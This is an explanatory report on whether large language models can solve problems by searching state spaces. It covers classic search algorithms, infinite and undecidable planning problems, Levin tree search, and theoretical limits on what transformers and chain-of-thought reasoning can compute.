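# Can large language models reason by searching a graph of possibilities, and what limits them when the possibilities are infinite?

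## What does it mean to reason by searching a graph?

State-space search is a problem-solving method from computer science. A solver describes the starting situation, the allowed moves and the goal, then explores sequences of moves until one reaches the goal. Drawing the situations as dots and the moves as arrows between them produces what mathematicians call a graph, so the method is also called graph search. Route planners, chess programs and automated theorem provers all use some form of it.

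Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now solve many problems of this kind, although nobody programmed them to search. Researchers disagree about how they do it. A model might work out the structure of a new problem and explore it, or it might have learned from so many solved problems that it can produce a plausible answer without exploring.

### A puzzle with two jugs

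A *state* is a complete description of one situation in a problem. In the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, "complete" means that the state contains all the information needed to predict what an action will do and to tell whether the state satisfies the goal. A *successor function* gives every state reachable from a given state in one move. A *goal test* checks whether a state satisfies the goal, and a *path* is a chain of states joined by moves.

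The task is to measure out exactly 4 litres using a tap, a drain and two unmarked jugs, one with a capacity of 3 litres and the other 5. Two numbers describe any state completely, so (3, 2) means 3 litres in the small jug and 2 in the large one. There are six possible moves, because each jug can be filled, emptied or poured into the other. Pouring stops when the jug being poured from is empty or the other is full. The start state is (0, 0), and a state passes the goal test if the large jug holds 4 litres.

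Breadth-first search looks at every state one move from the start, then every state two moves away, and so on. The program keeps a queue, called the *frontier*, of states that it has reached but not yet *expanded*, meaning that it hasn't worked out their successors. At each step the program takes the oldest state off the queue, tries the six moves in the order above, throws away any resulting state it has already seen, and puts the rest at the back of the queue.

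| Moves from start | New states, in order | How they arise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | start |
| 1 | (3, 0), (0, 5) | fill the small jug; fill the large jug |
| 2 | (3, 5), (0, 3), (3, 2) | from (3, 0), fill the large or pour into it; from (0, 5), pour into the small |
| 3 | (3, 3), (0, 2) | from (0, 3), fill the small; from (3, 2), empty the small |
| 4 | (1, 5), (2, 0) | from (3, 3), pour into the large; from (0, 2), pour into the small |
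| 5 | (1, 0), (2, 5) | from (1, 5), empty the large; from (2, 0), fill the large |
| 6 | (0, 1), (3, 4) | from (1, 0), pour into the large; from (2, 5), pour into the small |

The state (3, 4) passes the goal test. Tracing its ancestors back gives the solution: fill the large jug, pour it into the small one, empty the small one, pour the remaining 2 litres across, refill the large jug, and top up the small one. The search finishes all the states at one distance from the start before moving to the next distance, so no solution is shorter. The search generated 14 of the 16 states reachable under these rules. These 16 states are the *state space*. The start state and the successor function define them all, so nobody had to draw them beforehand.

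Depth-first search follows one line of moves as far as it goes and backs up only when it gets stuck. On this puzzle, with the same order of moves, a program that remembers where it has been goes from (3, 0) to (3, 5) to (0, 5) and eventually reaches (3, 4) in eight moves instead of six. Without that memory, it fills and empties the small jug forever, alternating between (3, 5) and (0, 5). The method's advantage is that it can need very little storage.

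Neither of these methods estimates how promising a state is. A *heuristic* does, usually by estimating the remaining distance to the goal. Greedy best-first search always expands the frontier state with the lowest estimate, so it works only as well as the heuristic does. In the jug puzzle, one could score a state by how far the large jug is from 4 litres. This is a bad heuristic because (0, 3) is one litre off but six moves from the goal, while (2, 0) is four litres off but two moves away.

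A* search (pronounced "A star") adds the cost of the path so far, g, to the estimated remaining cost, h, and expands the state with the lowest total. The road map of Romania in *Solving Problems by Searching*, a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, shows why g matters. From Sibiu to Bucharest, the road through Fagaras is 99 + 211 = 310 km, and the road through Rimnicu Vilcea and Pitesti is 80 + 97 + 101 = 278 km. A greedy search, which considers only h, goes through Fagaras because it is closer to Bucharest in a straight line, and ends up with a route 32 km longer. A* finds the shorter route before it stops. If the estimate never exceeds the true cost, A* always finds a lowest-cost path, though *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* makes an exception for pathological graphs.

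### Why search gets expensive

The *branching factor*, b, is the number of moves available from a state. If every state has b successors and the nearest solution is d moves away, breadth-first search may have to generate b + b² + … + b^d states, most of them at depth d. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* works through an example with b = 10, on a computer that generates a million states a second and uses 1,000 bytes to store each one.

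| Depth of solution | States generated | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11,110 | 11 milliseconds | 10.6 megabytes |
| 8 | about 10⁸ | 2 minutes | 103 gigabytes |
| 12 | about 10¹² | 13 days | 1 petabyte |
| 16 | about 10¹⁶ | 350 years | 10 exabytes |

Faster hardware would let the search go a few levels deeper in the same time, but the time and memory needed would still grow exponentially with depth. Depth-first search would need only 156 kilobytes of memory at depth 16, but it would still take 350 years.

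So two properties of a search can come apart. A search is *complete* if it always finds a solution when one exists, and *feasible* if it finds one within the time and memory available. Breadth-first search is complete whenever each state has finitely many successors, which is little comfort in the bottom row of the table. (State spaces with no end, such as the space of all proofs, make matters worse.)

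Most of the skill in searching is in avoiding the full b^d states. One way is to remember visited states. On a square grid with four moves per state, there are about a trillion paths of length 20 but only about 800 distinct squares within reach. Another way is to describe the problem better. In the eight queens puzzle, the goal is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. If each queen can go on any empty square, there are 1.8 × 10¹⁴ possible sequences of placements. Filling the columns from left to right and never using an attacked square reduces the state space to 2,057 states. A good heuristic prunes what remains. For example, cutting the effective branching factor from 10 to 2 would reduce 10¹⁶ states at depth 16 to about 65,000.

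### Language models, briefly

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. To produce an answer, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers train the network on an enormous amount of text by adjusting its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its predictions improve. Nearly all the models in this debate are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each combine information from different places in the text.

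A *forward pass* is one run of the network from input to next-token prediction. The number of layers is fixed, so the maximum number of sequential operations in a pass is the same for easy and hard questions. But a search needs a loop that runs until it finds something. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a single pass can apply a set list of operations in order, but struggles to choose each operation based on the last result and to stop when a condition is met.

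*Chain of thought* is the usual way around this. The model writes intermediate steps before its answer and can read them back as it continues. In the jug puzzle it might write "3 in the small jug, 2 in the large", and that line serves as memory for the next pass. The network runs again for each extra token, so a harder problem can get more computation unless the number of steps is capped.

A *reasoning model* is a language model that developers have trained further, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought. Roughly, the model attempts many problems, a checker rewards the attempts that end in a correct answer, and training makes text like that in the rewarded attempts more likely. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, was an early example. Such models often write out an option, drop it and go back to another, which looks like search, though the written search may not be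 what produces the answer.

### What people mean by general reasoning

"General reasoning" has no agreed definition. In *What is AI reasoning?*, Lawrence and Maasch (2026) complain that claims about reasoning in AI are common but definitions are loose or missing, so researchers only seem to understand one another. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) reviews several definitions of the "thinking logically and systematically" type and concludes that the word's meaning "is not clear at all".

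*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (eggsyntax, 2024), a LessWrong forum post about whether language models can reason in general and what the answer implies for AI forecasts, gives a workable informal definition of reasoning. It is the ability to think carefully and precisely, step by step, and to apply that sort of thinking in novel situations. The second part matters most. The post sets out the view of the AI researcher François Chollet, who holds that language models only appear to reason because they have seen so many problems to match against. eggsyntax calls the definition incomplete and open to dispute, and treats generality as a matter of degree. People are not fully general reasoners either, since hardly anyone could play seven-dimensional noughts and crosses in their head, even though its rules are simple.

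The word "novel" makes this definition difficult to apply. A model's training text may cover much of what people have written down, so it is hard to say which problems are new to the model.

Lawrence and Maasch define reasoning more strictly, as a process in which a reasoner applies rules exactly, moving from one state to the next until a stopping rule ends it. The reasoning is valid however the reasoner picks the rules, even at random. This definition fits one half of graph search well, since a successor function requires rules to be applied exactly. But it also means that a solver who pours water between jugs at random, and never makes a mistake about the result, is reasoning validly, even though they may take a very long time to reach 4 litres.

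Nwadike and colleagues make search central to reasoning, and quote John Locke, who described reasoning as a search for intermediate ideas when two ideas cannot be compared directly. In their formal version, a process starts from an input x and runs through states s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on, choosing each operation f based on the previous state, and halts at the first state that passes a test. This definition seems too loose because it includes procedures that never have two options to choose between. One such procedure starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and stops at 1. It qualifies because both the next step and the stopping time depend on the current state.

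A narrower definition makes the question about language models testable. Under this definition, a solver reasons generally if it can take the rules of a problem it has not met before, build a *problem model* from them (its own representation of the states, moves and goal) and then search that model feasibly. *Problem Solving as Search*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, similarly describes the basic case as an agent searching its own representation of the world for a way to its goal before it acts. A solver can fail at either step. In a water-jug puzzle, someone who wrongly believes that a jug can be half-filled by eye may search flawlessly but reach an invalid solution, while someone who understands the rules perfectly may give up after three moves.

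This definition assumes that the solver knows the rules and that each move has one predictable result. It doesn't cover weighing evidence or deciding which problem is worth solving. But it does provide a way to check a model's reasoning, because an experimenter can invent a puzzle, solve it with an ordinary program, count the states, and compare the model's work with the program's.

Some people would object that human problem solving doesn't look like this. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) defines general-purpose search as any process that accepts a problem from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it. Its example is someone planning a trip to the grocery store. They see that their calendar is tight and shops are plentiful, so they find a free hour first and then pick whichever shop is near, rather than listing whole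 plans and crossing out the bad ones. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on the post, replied that this definition is too broad, because inverting a matrix to fit a line through data also takes a problem and returns a solution. He would reserve "search" for processes that weigh proposals. Sourbut's restriction is more useful here, though the grocery example suggests that the things a solver weighs may be constraints or fragments of a plan.

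### Carrying out a search and approximating one

A search can take place before anyone asks the question. Suppose a programmer runs breadth-first search from each of the 16 jug states and stores the best first move for each. A solver that follows this table will measure out 4 litres perfectly without searching. This is *amortised search*, in which the solver searches once, during training, and afterwards outputs what the search would have found. In *explicit search*, the solver searches when the question arrives.

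A table of 16 entries stops working when the jugs change. A neural network may do much better, because it can learn regularities across many puzzles. One such regularity is a recipe that solves every solvable two-jug puzzle whose target fits in the larger jug: fill the large jug, pour it into the small one, empty the small one whenever it is full, refill the large one whenever it is empty, and keep going until the target appears. A network that had learned this recipe would pass a test on jug sizes it had never seen, without comparing any options.

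This is why we cannot tell the two apart from right answers, however many there are. Nwadike and colleagues make a similar point with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A model that has seen three such problems may still have to work out the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may answer the next by something like muscle memory, but both get the same score for a right answer. Wrong answers are no better as evidence, since an explicit search can also fail if it runs out of time or works from a faulty model.

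The line between search and stored knowledge is also blurry. A heuristic learned from experience is a form of amortised search, and the better it gets, the less exploring remains. We can still ask how much of the work a solver does after it receives the question, and whether it can do more when its stored knowledge runs out. No accepted test answers these questions, so this report uses four signs as working criteria, drawing partly on research on game-playing networks.

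1. The problem model holds for unseen cases. Change the jugs to 4 and 9 litres, or forbid emptying the large one, and the solver still gets the successors of each state right.
2. The solver compares alternatives. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, separate a plan, which is just a sequence of future actions, from a search, which generates several possible plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best. The plans may be partial, which leaves room for the grocery shopper.
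3. The choice depends causally on the comparison. If an experimenter reaches into the solver and makes a losing option look better, the solver should switch to it. A comparison that has no effect on the answer is decoration.
4. Work grows with difficulty. A problem with more alternatives to rule out should take more computation. The relevant measure is the exploring and not the length of the answer, because the pouring recipe also takes longer when the solution is longer.

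A network that plays Sokoban shows that some of these signs can appear without others. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez and colleagues (2019) gave trained networks up to ten idle steps at the start of a level, so that they could keep computing without new information. Their recurrent network, which applies the same layers repeatedly, solved about 5% more of the medium levels, while a simpler network did not improve. They counted improvement with extra computation as one of the essential properties of a planning algorithm.

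Taufeeque and colleagues then studied a network of the same design using probes, simple models trained to read information from the network's internal activity. They also edited that activity to see whether the network's behaviour changed accordingly. A probe for the direction in which each box would move predicted well, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 86%, and editing the information it read changed the network's action to match in 49% of cases on average. A probe for the player's own direction also predicted fairly well, at 72%, but editing worked only 7% of the time. A network can contain information that doesn't determine its actions, so a probe's accuracy alone is weak evidence of the causal sign.

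The box plan steers the network, and it gets longer and more accurate over the idle steps. But the researchers did not find the network holding two plans at once or assigning a value to each plan, and the benefit of extra thinking time did not correlate with the number of states that A* expands on the same level. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not generate and compare several plans, but they allow that it may search with a heuristic they failed to find.

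## What changes when the state space is infinite?

The jug puzzle has 16 states, so even an inefficient search of it ends. Many other problems have infinitely many states. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* gives an example from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, according to a reader's comment quoting the book on *All fours*, a page of number puzzles from *Plus*. The example starts with 4 and allows three operations, in any order and any number of times: factorial (4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24), square root, and floor, which rounds down to a whole number. Knuth conjectured that these operations can reach every positive integer. He proved it for the integers up to 208, according to ProofWiki's *Henry Ernest Dudeney/Modern Puzzles/58*.

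Reaching 5 takes eight moves.

| Move | Result |
|---|---|
| factorial | 24 |
| factorial | about 6.2 × 10²³ |
| square root | about 7.9 × 10¹¹ |
| square root | about 887,500 |
| square root | about 942 |
| square root | about 30.7 |
| square root | about 5.54 |
| floor | 5 |

The start, 4, is only one away from the goal, 5, but every path between them goes through the factorial of 24, which is more than 10²³ times larger than the goal. Without that step, a solver can reach only the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 24. A solver that discarded every number above a billion to limit its search would therefore never find 5.

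### Infinite depth and infinite branching

Each state in Knuth's puzzle has at most three successors, but paths can be arbitrarily long. A depth-first search that always tries the square root first goes from 4 to 2, then to 1.414, 1.189, 1.091 and so on, getting closer to 1 forever. In the jug puzzle, remembering visited states kept depth-first search out of an endless loop. That doesn't help here, because every root is a new number.

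Breadth-first search avoids this problem. At most 3^d states are d moves from the start, so the search finishes each level and moves on to the next. If a solution exists at any finite depth, the search will reach it. The same argument works whenever every state has finitely many successors.

This guarantee has little practical value. Knuth's puzzle has only 39 paths of up to three moves, but one three-move path ends at the factorial of 24!, a number with about 1.4 × 10²⁵ digits, too many for any computer to write out. A feasible search would have to postpone that state or find another way to represent it.

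Other problems have infinitely many moves from a single state. Someone proving a theorem can introduce any formula as an intermediate lemma, and someone writing a program can use any whole number as a constant. Breadth-first search would never finish the first level. If the moves from each state can be put in a numbered list, the solver can use *dovetailing* instead. In round n, it tries every sequence whose move numbers add up to n. Round 3, for example, consists of move 3 alone, move 2 then 1, move 1 then 2, and move 1 three times. Every round is finite, and the solver eventually tries every finite path.

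The order of the list can greatly affect how many sequences the solver has to try. A solution made of moves 5, 2 and 7 appears in round 14, after at most 16,383 sequences. If the last move were number 27 instead of 7, the solution would appear in round 34, after as many as 17 billion sequences.

One can also build each move from smaller pieces. A language model writes a proof step one token at a time from a finite vocabulary, so there are finitely many choices at each point, but the tree is deeper.

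Neither trick works for moves that involve arbitrary real numbers, since no numbered list contains them all. *Control variables* are quantities that a planner chooses each time it acts, such as how much water to pour. *Handling Infinite Domain Parameters in Planning Through Best-First Search* (2025) deals with them through partial expansion, which generates some of a state's successors and returns for more later. Trying amounts one by one is reasonable if a range of them would work, but it could easily miss a solution that needs one exact value.

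### Why no solver succeeds on every problem

If a problem has no solution, breadth-first search of an infinite space may never stop, and someone watching it can't tell whether it is about to succeed. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question *decidable* if some program always halts with the right answer, and *semi-decidable* if some program halts whenever the answer is yes but may run forever when the answer is no.

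In classical planning, a state is a list of facts that are each true or false, so n facts give at most 2^n states. The shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has fewer than 2^n moves. A solver that has searched that far without finding a plan can stop and report that none exists. But *WORKSWORLD* (2026), which introduces a planning domain for scheduling data workflows, notes that planning with numeric variables has no bound on plan length and is semi-decidable in the worst case.

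Malte Helmert proved in 2002 that planning with numeric variables is undecidable, even if actions only add fixed amounts to the variables and compare them with zero. *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable* (Helal and Lakemeyer, 2025) describes the idea behind the proof. An abacus program is a simple computer program that keeps whole numbers in registers, raises or lowers them, and checks whether they are zero. An abacus program with two registers can imitate any other program. Helmert represented each register with a numeric variable and used true-or-false facts to record which instruction comes next. The goal is for the program to halt, so a plan exists exactly when it does. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it halts, so no method can tell, for every numeric planning problem, whether it has a plan.

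Breadth-first search will still find a plan when one exists, but we can't say in general how long to wait. If we could calculate a maximum plan length from a problem's description, a solver could search up to that length and then stop, which would make an undecidable problem decidable. So some problems with short descriptions have solutions far too long for any computer to find. This limit also applies to people, as long as a program could in principle reproduce their reasoning. We therefore shouldn't fault a language model for failing to solve every problem of this kind.

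A computer can check a formal proof mechanically, so a program could find any proof that exists by listing all possible texts and checking each one. Dean and Naibo (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* that limits from computability and complexity theory still make discovering proofs inherently difficult. But these limits concern the worst case over all statements, so we can infer little from them about how hard a particular theorem is to prove. In practice, that difficulty depends on whether the problem has structure that lets a solver skip most of the search space.

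Planning with numeric variables can be undecidable even when a problem has very little structure. Helmert showed that problems with one numeric variable are decidable and problems with three are not. Gnad and colleagues (2023) then proved that two numeric variables and a single true-or-false fact already make planning undecidable. Helal and Lakemeyer showed that planning with two numeric variables and nothing else is decidable. Gnad and colleagues also used numeric planning to encode the unproven Collatz conjecture, which holds that the halving and tripling procedure from the previous section reaches 1 from every positive whole number.

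Helal and Lakemeyer's method searches over infinite sets of states instead of single states. In one of their examples, two variables, x and y, both start at 0, and the goal is y = −1. The first action adds 1 to y and is available while x is at most 0. The second adds 1 to x, subtracts 1 from y, and is available while y is at least 1. Breadth-first search would never halt, because it could keep raising y and finding new states. Their method instead represents sets of states as arithmetic progressions, such as "start at (0, 0) and add 1 to y any number of times". They prove that this search always halts, in this case with the answer that the goal can't be reached.

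For one-variable problems, *Structurally Restricted Fragments of Numeric Planning* uses another kind of structure. If such a problem has a solution, it has one that stays within an interval of values the solver can calculate beforehand, so the solver can ignore all values outside that interval.

### What good guidance is worth

Most problems don't come with a theorem like that, but a solver may still have some idea which moves are promising. A *policy* is a rule that gives each available move a probability. Language models are an obvious source of policies, since they already give a probability to every possible next token. A path's probability, written π, is the product of the probabilities of its moves.

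*Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) shows that a search that always expands the most probable path first can miss a goal even if it runs forever. For example, suppose a start state has two branches, each with probability 1/2. The left branch is an endless chain with only one move at each point, so every state on it keeps the probability 1/2. The right branch splits in two at every step, so its states have probabilities of 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Because these are lower than 1/2, the search follows the chain forever and never reaches a goal two moves down the right branch.

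Their solution comes from Levin search, a method that Leonid Levin published in 1973 for finding a program that solves a given problem. Levin search runs all possible programs side by side. Every program gets some of the time, but its share halves with each extra bit of length. A program that is ℓ bits long and needs t steps will finish after roughly t × 2^ℓ total steps.

*Levin tree search* applies this idea to paths. It always expands the state with the lowest value of d/π, where d is its depth. In the example above, the states on the chain have values of 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, while the goal has a value of 2 ÷ (1/4) = 8. The search therefore turns to the right branch after a few steps.

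This rule limits the number of expansions. Let C be the solution's depth divided by its probability, d/π. Every state expanded before the solution has a ratio of at most C, so the state at the end of each explored path has a depth of at most C times its probability. The probabilities of these end states add up to at most 1, so their depths add up to at most C. Every expanded state apart from the start lies on one of these paths, so the search expands at most C states before the solution, besides the start.

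*Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2023) counts the start as depth 0, which gives a limit of 1 + d/π expansions. The 2018 version used d + 1 in place of d, which makes almost no difference. For a solution of 30 moves, the 2023 limit is 1 + 30/π expansions.

| Probability the policy gives to each correct move | Probability of the whole path | Maximum expansions |
|---|---|---|
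| 0.1 | 10⁻³⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ |
| 0.5 | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.9 | 0.042 | about 700 |
| 0.9 for 29 moves, 0.001 for one | 0.000047 | about 640,000 |

The number of available moves doesn't appear in the formula, so the limit would be the same if a state had a million successors, or infinitely many that the solver could list from most to least likely. Dovetailing is close to a special case, in which the policy gives probability 1/2 to the first move on the list, 1/4 to the second, and so on.

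The last row of the table matters most for new problems. A single surprising move makes the limit about 900 times higher, even though the policy is excellent everywhere else. If the policy gives a necessary move zero probability, the search will never find the solution. A policy learned from familiar problems might do this when a new problem needs an unusual step.

These figures are upper limits. If every state has two successors and the policy gives both equal probability, finding a goal 30 moves deep takes roughly one to two billion expansions, compared with the limit of 32 billion.

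Orseau, Hutter and Lelis kept the search method the same and changed the policy. On the 24-tile sliding puzzle, Levin tree search failed on most test cases with a neural network as the policy, but solved every case in a fraction of a second with a policy built from simple patterns in the puzzle. With the pattern-based policy, it also solved Rubik's cubes in a few hundred expansions, compared with hundreds of thousands for earlier machine-learning methods. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) uses a language model as the policy, where each move is a short piece of written reasoning.

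Sampling whole attempts from the policy can be faster than Levin tree search when a problem has many solutions. Suppose there are 1,000 solutions of 30 moves, each with a probability of one in a million. Levin tree search guarantees a solution within about 30 million expansions. Sampled attempts succeed one time in a thousand, so they need about 30,000 moves on average. But when there is only one solution, sampling wastes effort by repeating attempts, and if each attempt has a fixed maximum length, it can't find longer solutions. Orseau and colleagues address the length problem by varying the maximum in the pattern 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 8 and so on, which takes some extra time.

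### Constraints, abstraction and subgoals

A solver can also change what it searches over. In Knuth's puzzle, it could work with logarithms instead of the numbers. Taking a square root halves the logarithm, and the floor of a number is 5 if its base-10 logarithm is at least 0.699 and less than 0.778. The logarithm of 24 is 1.380, and halving it gives 0.690, just below that range. The logarithm of 24! is 23.79, and halving it five times gives 0.74, which is within the range. With this abstraction, the solver no longer has to handle 24-digit numbers. A constraint also rules out nearly all sequences of roots and floors, so the solver only has to choose which factorials to take.

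Subgoals shorten the search. With 10 moves per state, finding a solution 12 moves away by breadth-first search requires examining about 10¹² states. If the solver knows one state halfway along the path, it can do two searches of depth six, which examine about 2.2 million states in total. But it has to find a suitable halfway state first. *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks*, presented at NeurIPS 2021, trains a transformer to propose subgoals and gives them to a best-first search. This method achieved the best results at the time on INT, a benchmark of inequality proofs, with modest computation.

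johnswentworth, whose grocery shopper picks a free hour before picking a shop, thinks that most of the efficiency of human planning comes from techniques like these. He contrasts them with "babble and prune", meaning proposing complete solutions and discarding the bad ones. Someone looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can first look for a route to Sacramento, which is a smaller problem of the same type, so a general search procedure can call itself to solve it.

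He also explains how a general solver could get its heuristics, which tend to be specific to one kind of problem. One way is *relaxation*, which means dropping some of the constraints, solving the easier problem, and using the answer as a guide to the original one. If you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line, and its length is a useful estimate of the distance remaining. The straight-line distances on the map of Romania work the same way, and they help with any pair of cities. A solver that can relax problems can therefore make heuristics for a new domain. Leon Lang, commenting on the post, doubted that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction, because the solver already needs a good sense of how to break the problem down.

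*Reasoning is not search*, an online post, goes further and argues that people often constrain a problem until there is almost nothing left to search. It responds to plans to improve language models by adding the kind of tree search used in game-playing programs. The author describes a chess game in which they had to move a rook. Most rook moves allowed a defence with the queen and bishop. Three didn't, and the author chose one that sacrificed the rook and led to checkmate. By their account, they found constraints on the next move and then looked for moves that satisfied them, with very little tree search.

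The post's example still involves search, though the post is right that people don't look through millions of positions. The author considered several rook moves, worked out the replies and rejected the moves that failed. More generally, constraint solving is usually a search over partial solutions. A typical solver fills in one part of the answer, checks what this rules out, and goes back if it gets stuck. In the eight queens puzzle, for example, filling the board column by column is a search in which each state is a partly filled board. Lang raised a similar objection to johnswentworth, asking whether finding something that satisfies a constraint doesn't also involve babbling. johnswentworth replied that babbling is fine once a problem is small, and that most of the work is in making it small.

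A commenter on the chess post noted that game programs also skip lines of play that can't affect their choice, so with good move ordering they wouldn't need much tree search either. The author replied that people narrow the search using structure that is specific to a problem and may be completely new, and that existing programs do nothing comparable. This claim is more interesting than the one in the title because it concerns where the constraints come from. However, one remembered chess game is weak evidence for it, and experiments are needed to show how well language models find such structure.

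johnswentworth expected trained networks to develop general-purpose search. He argued that training favours compact solutions, and one search procedure that works for many goals takes less space than a separate method for each. Ivan Vendrov, another commenter, doubted the argument from compactness but said the post had made him substantially more inclined to expect something like A* inside trained networks. He thought that the advantage of a procedure that calls itself would apply only to recurrent networks, such as the Sokoban player, and noted that transformers are not built that way. A transformer that writes a chain of thought does run its layers repeatedly, but each new pass has to build on the text written so far.

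## Can a transformer carry out search, and does training teach it to?

A transformer could fail to search because no setting of its internal numbers, or *weights*, carries out the procedure, or because training never finds a setting that does. Theorists study the first possibility by working out which problems a transformer could solve with ideal weights, while experimenters study the second by training small networks on generated puzzles and examining what they learn.

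Much of this work uses *reachability*, the task of deciding whether a path leads from one given node of a directed graph to another. The prompt lists all the graph's edges, so the solver doesn't have to work out any successors from rules. For example, "can (0, 0) lead to (3, 4)?" would be a reachability question if the prompt listed the 16 states of the jug puzzle and all the moves between them.

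### What one forward pass can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but paths get longer as graphs get bigger. This suggests that a single forward pass will always fail on a big enough graph.

The formal argument uses threshold circuits, which are networks of simple gates, some of which check whether enough of their inputs are on. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input length n (like n³, not 2ⁿ). Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, summarise earlier proofs that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. Roughly, a few layers of gates can reproduce the sums, products and comparisons in each transformer layer, so a circuit with a fixed number of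 layers can reproduce the whole transformer.

Reachability on directed graphs belongs to NL, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer could solve with very little memory if it always guessed correctly. For reachability, it would guess the path one node at a time and store only the current node. Reachability is *complete* for NL, meaning every other problem in the class can be translated into it. If TC⁰ circuits could decide reachability on graphs of every size, TC⁰ would therefore contain all of NL. Complexity theorists generally believe that it doesn't, but nobody has proved this, so the limit on transformers depends on that assumption.

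The limit also concerns graphs of *every* size. If the size is capped, a deep enough transformer can succeed, and Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculate the required depth in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*. Their method repeatedly doubles the length of the paths it can detect. To check for a path of up to eight moves from i to j, it looks for a node k with paths of up to four moves from i to k and from k to j. It finds the four-move paths from two-move paths in the same way, and so on down to single edges. If a path exists between two nodes of an n-node graph, the shortest one has fewer than n moves, so log₂ n rounds are enough. Each round uses two layers, and setting up and reading off the answer takes 18 more.

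| Nodes in the graph | Layers needed |
|---|---|
| 128 | 32 |
| 1,024 | 38 |
| about 1 million | 58 |
| about 2.1 billion | 80 |

The theorem describes how depth has to grow, but it doesn't mean that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, could handle graphs of 128 or 2.1 billion nodes. Depth looks like a mild constraint, since the model has 80 layers, but the construction also needs n³ blank tokens in the prompt as working space, where n is the number of nodes. That is about 2 million tokens for the smaller graph and about 10²⁸ for the larger. Some of the construction's attention heads must also read tokens further to the right, which ordinary language models can't do.

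Adding width instead of depth would be much less efficient. A transformer with a fixed number of layers stays inside TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially.

Merrill and Sabharwal also tested whether training finds solutions of this kind. They used a different task, in which the network combines a long series of rearrangements of five objects. The length of the series it could handle grew exponentially with the number of layers, in line with the theory. So for at least one step-by-step problem, networks learn close to what they can express.

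### What written steps add

How much chain of thought helps depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, n.

| Steps before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | still only problems in TC⁰ |
| about n | also every problem that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve |
| polynomial in n | exactly the problems that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time |

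Reachability is in the last group and can be solved in a quadratic number of steps. The main construction in Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 paper is a transformer that imitates one step of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, with each token it writes. With no limit on the number of tokens, it could run any program, including every search algorithm in the first two sections.

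This result assumes an idealised transformer with simplified attention, slightly unusual normalisation, and internal numbers that become more precise as the chain gets longer. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites work by Li and colleagues that does not need this growing precision. They showed that writing out steps lets a transformer with a constant number of layers solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

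"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the length of the prompt. When the prompt lists the whole graph, breadth-first search takes time roughly proportional to the prompt's length. But when the prompt gives only rules, the state space can be exponentially larger than the prompt. Fifty true-or-false facts allow about 10¹⁵ states, too many for a chain of thought of practical length to list. Merrill and Sabharwal think that even a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer is probably impractical.

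### Holding many nodes in one vector

A model writing a chain of thought must choose one token at a time. In a *continuous chain of thought*, the model instead takes the vector (a list of numbers) it has just produced as its next input. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reasoning by Superposition* that, using this method, a two-layer transformer can determine whether one node in a graph can be reached from another in about as many steps as there are moves between the graph's two most distant nodes.

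In their construction, each node v has its own vector u_v. If V_c is the set of nodes within c moves of the start, the thought after c steps is

(sum of u_v over every v in V_c) ÷ √|V_c|.

The first layer copies the two end nodes of each edge in the prompt onto that edge. The second layer compares the current thought, which is a sum of nodes, with all the edges at once, picks out the edges that begin at a node in that sum, and adds the nodes they lead to. A filter then removes faint traces of other nodes and evens out the weights. These steps amount to one round of breadth-first search. On a written-out graph of the jug puzzle, the second thought would blend (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 5), (3, 5), (0, 3) and (3, 2), and the sixth would include the goal.

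For written chains of thought, the best known construction takes on the order of n² steps for a graph of n nodes. Nobody has proved that so many are necessary, so the gap could shrink. Breadth-first search also still needs memory that grows with the graph. In the proof, each node has its own independent direction, so the vector must have at least as many entries as the graph has nodes.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer network this way, on problems that take three or four moves and have two candidate destinations. It was almost always right. Networks that wrote ordinary steps solved about 75% of the problems with two layers and 83% with 12, where guessing would give 50%. The continuous thoughts were more similar to reachable nodes than to unreachable ones, even though training had shown the network only the correct path. Zhu and colleagues did not explain why this happens. *Emergence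 of Superposition* (2025) studies the training dynamics on the same task.

### What small networks learn from graphs

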